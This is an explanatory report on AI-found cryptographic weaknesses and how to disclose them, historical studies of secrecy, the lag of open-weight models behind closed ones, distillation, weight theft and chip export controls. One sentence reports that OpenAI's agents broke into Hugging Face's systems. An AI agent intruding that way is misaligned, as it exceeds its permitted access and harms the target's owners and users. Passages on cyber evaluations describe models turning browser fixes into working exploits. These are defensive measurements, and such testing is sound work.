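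Within hours of the NSA's advisory, outsiders were trying to deduce what the companies had found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He noted that the NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but did not list RSA as a problem. The agency also accepted combining an older 256-bit curve with ML-KEM, which it had previously opposed, presumably because software makers already offer that combination widely. Valsorda reasoned that the attack probably needs only ordinary computers, because the agency reported no advance in building quantum ones.

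His inference may be wrong. The NSA had removed the common 256-bit curve from its list for national security systems about a decade earlier, so a list of unapproved algorithms would have included it anyway. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had reviewed Anthropic's lattice result before publication, raised this objection and called the claim about 256-bit curves an unproven hypothesis. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that he considered the warning serious but no reason for panic. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek reported that the cryptographers he talks to were taking it "deadly seriously" and that the timetable for replacing old encryption had abruptly changed.

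The uncertainty has left engineers with conflicting advice. Valsorda recommends RSA or a larger elliptic curve as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures, but Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. An engineer who follows Valsorda could spend months moving a system to RSA and then learn that RSA is weak too, while one who follows Prince might rush to replace equipment that was safe for now. Investors faced the same uncertainty. Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit curve, fell by as much as 14 per cent after Prince's posts, although Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, found no public evidence of a practical attack on it.

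For the lattice papers, by contrast, cryptographers had an organised way to judge the claim. Twenty-one of them, from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which aims to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. The group found that Anthropic's work "falls far short" of breaking the new standards. It urged organisations to keep adopting them because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. The agencies said they had assessed the other discovery in consultation with the companies. They did not point to a comparable public review, so outsiders have to trust institutions that have a stake in the matter. The NSA has reason both to warn Americans about a weak cipher and to use the weakness against foreigners while it lasts.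 Its public warning makes any such advantage less useful, which is some evidence that it put defence first.

OpenAI went further than withholding results. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. This avoids the influenza board's problem of deciding what to do with a dangerous result that already exists. It also means that OpenAI will not use its models to find and warn others of weaknesses that a rival or a hostile state may discover. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor and member of the review group, wants cryptographers to use the most capable models to test existing systems before attackers do.

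### Comparison with ordinary coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in software customarily tell its maker privately, and both sides publish once customers can install a repair. A deadline keeps the maker from delaying indefinitely. Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, normally allows 90 days. After publication, anyone can check whether the flaw was real and whether the repair works.

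Some earlier flaws required coordination over a longer period or among more companies. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way to misdirect internet users by corrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Many companies released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it a month later. But 13 days after the fixes appeared, one of them guessed it and a firm that knew the details accidentally confirmed them. In 2017 Czech researchers found that certain chips generated weak RSA keys. They gave the manufacturer about eight months before disclosing the flaw, which affected some 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

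The findings of December 2026 fit this custom badly because no single manufacturer can fix a mathematical weakness, and a 90-day deadline would expire long before most users could protect themselves. If Valsorda is right, the affected curves are in browsers, phones, bank cards, door locks and satellites, some of which cannot accept new software. Cloudflare has brought forward its full move to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027. The US government's deadline for federal systems is 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

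Waiting until 2030 would require the companies and agencies to keep the method secret for at least three years. GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for three years and five months, when few people outside government were looking and nobody knew there was anything to find. The existence of the new method is already public, and other developers can use their own models to investigate the clues in the NSA's list. The joint statement predicts that such capabilities will reach criminals and hostile states. The closest precedent for announcing a flaw without describing it is the hash function corrected in 1995, and human researchers found that flaw in about three years without AI.

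One compromise is to name the affected systems but keep the method private. Engineers would then know what to replace first, though attackers would know where to look. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that someone has a result without learning how it works. Google withheld a quantum-computing result earlier in 2026 to prevent misuse, but the attempt "backfired", according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, an article on using such proofs to hide research.

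Even keeping the method perfectly secret would protect only some users. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If someone sends a medical record or a diplomatic cable over a weakly encrypted connection today, fixing the encryption later will not protect the stored copy, so the sender needs to know now which encryption to avoid.

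## Experiments and statistical studies of secrecy

The histories of the bomb and of cryptography show how long particular secrets lasted, but they can't show what would have happened without secrecy, because each episode happened only once. Researchers have tried to find out by staging an experiment and by comparing inventions that were alike except in how long they stayed secret.

### The Nth Country Experiment

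In the 1950s American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to speak of an "Nth country". In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether such a country could design a bomb from published sources alone.

The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to work on the problem half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer with a new doctorate, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. Selden had studied liquid helium, and Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics, though he had learned some for his thesis.

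The laboratory's partly declassified *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, ed., 1967) sets out the operating rules. The three physicists could read anything unclassified. They could also ask the laboratory to run calculations or experiments, but they had to define each problem themselves, in writing, and the staff answered only what they had asked. A committee also supervised them in writing, to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). The physicists still needed security clearances because their own ideas were "born classified". Their list of possible leaks included a colleague's odd paperweight, which they decided not to ask about.

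They submitted a final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on writing reports. Two Livermore physicists calculated how the device would perform, using computer programs that the designers had not had, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967 without building it. The reviewers disagreed with some of the designers' figures and thought them too confident about the size of the explosion, but the design would have worked. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Frank told Dobson that the blast would have been of the same order as Hiroshima.

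The experiment left out most of what a real country would have to do. Its rules required the physicists to assume that they could have any material in any shape, so they did not have to solve problems of procurement or manufacture. They did not have to produce fissionable material either. The laboratory's cost study identified this as the major expense, and estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff to run them. Nobody tested the weapon, which would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck but not on a missile.

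It was also a single trial with a strong team. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use Livermore's computers. But they worked part-time, could not discuss their ideas with engineers, and put off some requests for fear of looking foolish. They also chose the harder of two approaches partly because it interested them more, and the reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently. A real programme could therefore have been faster or slower.

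The experiment had no second team with access to the secrets, so it could not measure how much secrecy had slowed the first team. It did establish that twenty years of secrecy about bomb design had not prevented the team from designing a bomb. The physicists named two advantages they had over the scientists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read two decades of open research on explosives and reactors. Keeping the design secret removed neither advantage. The laboratory let its staff disclose that the experiment had used only open sources and had succeeded, but classified almost everything else. In the documents released in 2025, the Energy Department still withheld the list of publications that the three physicists had read.

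### Eleven thousand wartime patents

A statistical study of secrecy requires many secrets, preferably including some that ended for reasons unrelated to their content. The US patent office's secrecy orders in the Second World War met both conditions. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war. Among the granted patents he could trace, the orders covered 45 per cent of applications in cryptography and 38 per cent in radar.

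Any one of four reviewing agencies could have a patent application made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave secrecy orders in place. On 30 November 1945, the patent office lifted nearly all of the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

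The Federation of American Scientists reports that the number of US patent secrecy orders in force had grown to 6,471 by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Most of these are older orders that agencies have renewed. New orders are much rarer than in wartime, at about one for every 5,000 patent applications between 2005 and 2015.

Secret inventions differ from open ones, which makes the effect of secrecy hard to measure. Economists often count the later patents that cite a patent as a rough measure of the inventions that build on it. Gross found that the wartime secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as other patents from the same field and year. This is more likely because reviewers picked out the more important inventions than because secrecy helps later inventors.

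Gross addressed this problem by using the orders' common end date. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. An order delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average, and those filed in 1945 hardly at all. He compared secret patents with open ones from the same field and year, and looked at how the gap between them changed over the war. If reviewers applied the same standard throughout, the change reflects the length of secrecy. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later. Patents that reviewers had examined but left open showed no such pattern. The difference came from citations by inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on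 work without permanently burying the original ideas.

This result needs some caution because Gross found no effect across all the patents together or among government contractors. His explanation for the contractors is that they could get permission to share secret inventions with one another. That is plausible, but an effect that appears in only one group is weaker evidence than one that appears in every group. The patent office also did not print citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing from the data.

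The orders had a larger effect on the companies that received them. Gross estimates that when all of a company's wartime applications in a field were made secret, its likelihood of patenting in that field in the five years after the war fell by 27 percentage points relative to a company with almost none made secret. For companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it fell by 67 points. Most of the effect lasted into the late 1950s. These companies may have stopped inventing, or only stopped patenting. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because large companies can rely on trade secrets more easily and so would have reacted more than small ones if companies had only stopped patenting.

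Secrecy also kept products off the market for a time. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from open patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Secrecy may have done little harm to invention as a whole, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, but Gross had no good comparison group to test this.

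The orders appear to have kept information out of print. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents through the text of other patents and through books Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. However, patent orders were only one part of wartime security, and the result would look the same if the army's own classification rules alone had kept these words out of print.

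### A worked example

A patent receives no citations while it is secret, so *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) instead examines the earlier patents that the secret inventions built on.

Suppose two companies patent different radar antennas in 1980, and by 1986 each patent has three citations from later patents, so the two antennas look equally promising. In 1986 someone files an improvement to each antenna. The government makes the improvement to the first antenna secret, while the improvement to the second is published. If inventors lose something by not seeing the secret improvement, fewer of them should later build on the first antenna than on the second.

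De Rassenfosse and colleagues looked for such pairs among patents from 1982 to 2000. They matched the secret improvements with open ones from the same field and year. They then matched the earlier patents by field, year, whether the owner was American, and the exact number of citations received before the secrecy order. For orders that lasted at least three years, this left 505 earlier patents with a secret successor and 1,244 with an open one.

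| Average citations to the earlier patent | Successor secret | Successor open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| From the order until the secret patent's publication | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| From the order until five years after publication | 3.67 | 6.23 |

The groups are equal in the first row by design. In the second, the earlier patents with a secret successor have 1.39 fewer citations, or 1.35 fewer after adjustment for other characteristics. The paper reports a fall of about 40 per cent, dividing the gap by the average for the whole sample. Dividing by the average for patents with open successors gives 36 per cent, and another statistical method in the paper gives 29 per cent. The gap did not close in the five years after publication, when patents with secret successors gained 1.34 citations and those with open successors gained 2.51.

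Matching on past citations does not rule out every difference, and the government may tend to choose lines of work that were about to stall anyway. To test this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues examined orders that lasted less than a year. At the time, the patent office published applications only when it granted them, typically after about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. If the government were picking declining fields, citations should have fallen for these applications too, but the estimates are close to zero. The estimate for the period of secrecy is too imprecise to exclude a large fall, while the one that runs to five years after publication makes a fall of more than about a fifth unlikely.

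Another possibility is that companies kept inventing but stopped filing patents in sensitive fields. If so, citations from defence contractors should have fallen most, because contractors know most about secrecy orders. Instead, relative to each group's average, citations from contractors fell by about 27 per cent and those from other companies by about 72 per cent. The wartime contractors in Gross's study were unaffected. Both results suggest that secrecy hinders people inside the security system least, because they have other ways to hear about the work. Citations from companies more than 1,000 kilometres away fell by about a third, but there was no clear fall in those from companies within 100 kilometres. Nearby companies may learn through local contacts, or they may already be working on the same problems.

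The sample contains only orders that the government later lifted. Matching cannot make up for the missing orders, which may well include those on the most sensitive inventions.

### When whole communities lose contact

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when scientists on opposite sides of the First World War lost access to one another's work. The break lasted into the 1920s because Allied scientists continued to boycott their German and Austrian colleagues after the war.

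The study compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy side with those whose fields had relied on leading research from their own. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The fall was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent, so a few important papers seem to account for much of the loss. But the war stopped visits, letters and conferences as well as journals, and the study cannot isolate the effect of missing publications. Fields that had relied on German research, such as chemistry, may also have lost more people to war work.

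In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's largest public funder of medical research, began to investigate scientists over undisclosed foreign ties, chiefly to China. It did not order anyone to keep anything secret. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare Americans who had worked with colleagues in China with Americans who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of the first group fell relative to the second, and it fell most in fields with a lot of Chinese collaboration. The agency investigated only a small fraction of these people, so most of the decline must have come from scientists who were never accused of anything. The pandemic may have caused some of the decline, since it began during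 the period and closed China to visitors for longer than most countries.

### The harm that secrecy prevents

These studies agree that secrecy slows work that would have built on the hidden information, and the patent evidence suggests that this work does not catch up later. Their findings on leaks are less consistent. Wartime orders kept particular words out of print for years, yet three newcomers at Livermore designed a nuclear weapon without leaked information. Secrecy seems to protect a specific document much better than the general ability to do what the document describes.

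None of these studies measures the benefit governments seek from secrecy. Economists can count inventions that build on earlier ones, but there is no public record of the weapons a hostile state failed to build, and a state that did learn a secret would hide that too. Soviet engineers who read a stolen patent application would not have cited it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues left foreign citations out of their count, so their estimate covers American inventors and not the foreigners from whom the orders were meant to hide the inventions. The fall in citations is some evidence that the orders hid the inventions, but it also reflects the later inventions that were lost as a result. Even if a government could measure that loss perfectly, it would not know whether an order was worthwhile, because one prevented disaster might outweigh thousands of lost patents.

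### From patents and physics to AI

The patent study that found a clear effect looked at secrets kept for three years or more, while AI developers often overtake one another within months. The study's short secrecy orders had no effect because patents took two years to appear anyway, so this result does not show that delaying the publication of AI research by less than a year would be harmless. AI researchers are used to reading new results within weeks and would notice a delay of six months.

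Compulsory and voluntary secrecy also affect the owner differently. An inventor under a secrecy order usually cannot sell the invention, which is probably why small companies abandoned whole fields after the war. An AI company that hides its training methods can still sell access to the model, and it may invest more because rivals cannot copy the methods. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn against applying their result to voluntary secrecy. But outsiders lose the chance to build on the work in both cases, and the finding that insiders lose least probably still applies. If a government or company shares its results with a few partners, those partners may see little of the damage to everyone else.

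The Livermore physicists' two advantages are even greater for anyone who wants to copy a frontier model. Developers sell their models, so rivals know what is possible, and the open literature is very large. But the experiment's rules let the physicists assume that somebody else would make the parts. Training is AI's equivalent of manufacture, and a team with a good design still has to obtain the chips for it. Where a model is cheap to train, a capable reader can come close to reproducing it, as the two students who rebuilt GPT-2 did.

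Testing is easier in AI. The three physicists spent much of their time on calculations because their design would never be detonated. An AI developer can train a small version, measure its performance and correct the mistakes the same week. A rival with only a rough idea of a secret method can therefore work out the rest by trial and error, as long as it has chips to run the experiments.

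## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

Few outsiders have enough chips to rebuild a frontier model by trial and error. Most have to wait until a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers call this wait the open-weight lag and estimate it by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines each model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how long clearly better models of any kind had been available. The average was four months.

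For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). On those scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least six months behind at the end of May, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release. But the scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from randomly resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That lenient rule gives the four-month average lag. If the open model must simply have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

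Governments worry most about models that can attack computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate measurement of that ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model from five months before it.

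AISI also uses simulated company networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. One network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than another Anthropic model from seven months earlier, which was not a leading model even then. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and they lack the active defenders of a real one. It put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

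CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, put the cyber lag at six to seven months, a little longer than earlier estimates, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't establish that the lag has grown since July. Its cyber score combines about fifteen benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains.

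| Reading | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, early 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

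The time open developers take to catch up with closed models varies widely around the average. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, only four months after OpenAI introduced the first closed one.

### What the lag leaves out

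A developer can tune its model to do well on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can study. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which suggests that their developers do more of this tuning. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. Private benchmarks may instead overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

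Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also doubts that one popular index represents the true frontier. He expects open models to stay close in programming, where developers have plenty of public code to train on and can check the answers automatically.

Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so a lag measured between public releases leaves out the months when only the developer had the capability. Lead time, counted from when the developer first has the capability, is therefore longer than the lag.

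The lag is also a poor measure of how much further an open model has to go. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 60. After a jump like this, the lag may look short until the next open model fails to make the same jump. AISI warned that its July result doesn't predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still the strongest open model AISI and CAISI had tested.

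The lag depends most on whether companies choose to publish their weights, and they change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. Baidu, a Chinese company previously committed to closed models, began to publish weights after DeepSeek's success. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stopped publishing, the measured lag would soon grow by a month every month, even though Chinese companies would be no less capable.

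Some models with published weights are too large for most people to run. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about eighteen Nvidia H100 chips. A company or a criminal group can rent that many, but few individuals own them. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

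### When a small developer can afford its own

Suppose nobody publishes weights and a small developer has to train its own model. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as chips and algorithms improve. If it starts at C and falls by a factor g each year, it is C/gᵗ after t years. The developer can afford the model once this has fallen to its budget, B. At that point gᵗ = C/B, so

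t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

A developer with $1 million can afford a $100 million model once its cost has fallen 100-fold. If costs fall threefold each year, this takes ln(100)/ln(3), or 4.2 years. If they fall sixfold, it takes ln(100)/ln(6), or 2.6 years.

| Budget | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
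| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.9 years |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collected figures from which g can be calculated. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 each year. The rate can also be calculated from its causes. The computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, which together give a g of about 3.6.

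The case for g = 6 is weaker. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Assuming the same improvement in chips, g is about 4 but could be from 2.6 to 7.5, so 6 is possible but towards the fast end.

The formula probably understates the wait for a developer that starts from nothing. It assumes that everyone learns of better algorithms at once, but companies now keep many of them secret. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) use much more computing power for experiments than for final runs.

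The two measures differ because they make different assumptions about who pays for training. The open-weight lag ends when one well-funded company publishes a model, which everyone else then gets for free. The affordability formula applies to a developer that pays for its own training. For a developer with a budget of $1 million, published weights make a capability available roughly two to four years earlier. A worldwide ban on publishing weights could therefore delay access by at most about that long. The delay would probably be shorter, because developers with $10 million could train such a model within one or two years, and if even one of them ignored the ban and published its weights, everyone would have access.

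### Cheaper training also helps the largest developers

Pilz and colleagues explain why falling training costs do not necessarily erode the leaders' advantage. Cheaper training has an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets each developer reach a higher level with the same money.

If three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on a model, and g is 4, the second can train what the first trained at the start after 20 months, and the third can after 40 months. But by then the first developer's $100 million buys a hundred times as much effective computing as it did at the start. The first developer still has ten times as much as the second and a hundred times as much as the third, so it will usually be the first to find the next new capability, whether useful or dangerous.

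Real leaders also raise their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that leaders doubled their investment in training every two years. At that rate, with g at 3, each year adds about four months to the wait for the newest model for a developer with a fixed budget. Leaders also benefit first from the algorithms and chips they design.

A performance ceiling can end this advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by training a better one. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, weaker developers eventually catch up, and safety then depends on whether defence is possible. A company with the best protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Some specialised models also need little computing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting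 the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing of GPT-3, so developers with small budgets would not have to wait long to train similar models.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare for wider access. This is persuasive for general-purpose models if the developer discovers what its model can do, but some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after many people have used the model.

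### How capabilities leave a company

Publishing methods used to be an important way for AI capabilities to spread. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Papers from the leading companies now give rivals less to copy, though papers from open developers also help the leading companies.

**Independent rediscovery** has partly filled the gap. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its version, and speculates that OpenAI used 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Like the physicists at Livermore, these teams knew from the start that it could be done. Even a rival that understood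 a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to improve its own model.

**Staff moves** spread unpublished know-how. Pilz and colleagues think that better training methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Judging by pay, the leading companies seem to attract more of this talent than they lose. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but salary data don't measure how much capability they take with them.

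Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. DeepSeek used the outputs of its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba. The largest of these scored 94 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97 for R1, and 62 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 72 for R1. The smallest scored 84 per cent in mathematics and 34 per cent in science. Distillation into a small model therefore preserves a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge.

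In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, alleging more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in a 2025 *Nature* paper, saying that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages it used may have included some of their output. Critics replied that the American companies had also trained on people's work without asking.

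Outsiders cannot check the account records, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Even accurate records would not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. But a strong reasoning model usually also needs a lot of its own trial and error, which requires chips.

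In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage, and that the disadvantage may grow as American companies build larger data centres and export controls restrict Chinese ones. Companies can limit distillation by selling their best models only to selected customers, but they then lose income from other customers.

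**Theft** could cut the lag to nothing, because a thief may take a model before its developer releases it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professionals looking for easy targets. A company needs the fourth level to withstand routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and the fifth to withstand their top-priority operations. Developers were still short of the third level in 2025, so they could not count on withstanding either kind of operation.

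In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files in 2022 and 2023, while he was building ties with technology companies in China. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, not model weights. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. Defences against outside hackers would not have stopped Ding, because he was an insider, and Google did not notice the copying until more than a year after he began.

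### Whether a few months are enough

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a sharp rise in disclosures of software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos, which suggests that defenders are using this time. However, attackers can still exploit a disclosed flaw until people install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers.

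Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before they send the update to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could use AI to exploit this delay. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. The model was months behind the frontier, but that lag did not protect users who were still waiting for the update. They needed to receive it before an attacker could finish building an attack.

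In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed and argued that it was too late to confine such abilities to trustworthy users. Kimi K3's weak results a month later suggest that he overstated this for the most difficult attacks. But an attacker may not need the most capable model to get into a badly maintained network. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

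Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

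How useful a six-month lag is therefore depends on what has to change. Six months is plenty for a browser maker that can send a repair to every user within weeks. A hospital may have to wait for a supplier to update its equipment, and replacing weak encryption across a whole economy takes years. The lag is also most useful to defenders whom the closed model's developer has accepted as customers. Other defenders can test their systems only with the same open models that attackers have.

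## Export controls on chips and model weights

A developer that trails the frontier by a few months still needs chips to catch up. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips out of China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified this by citing China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces.

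### Why chips come first

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A server with eight Nvidia H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and travels as freight, which somebody has to declare to customs and deliver to an address. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts export controls among the few tools that can stop a buyer before it accumulates a dangerous amount of computing power, because they apply at the border.

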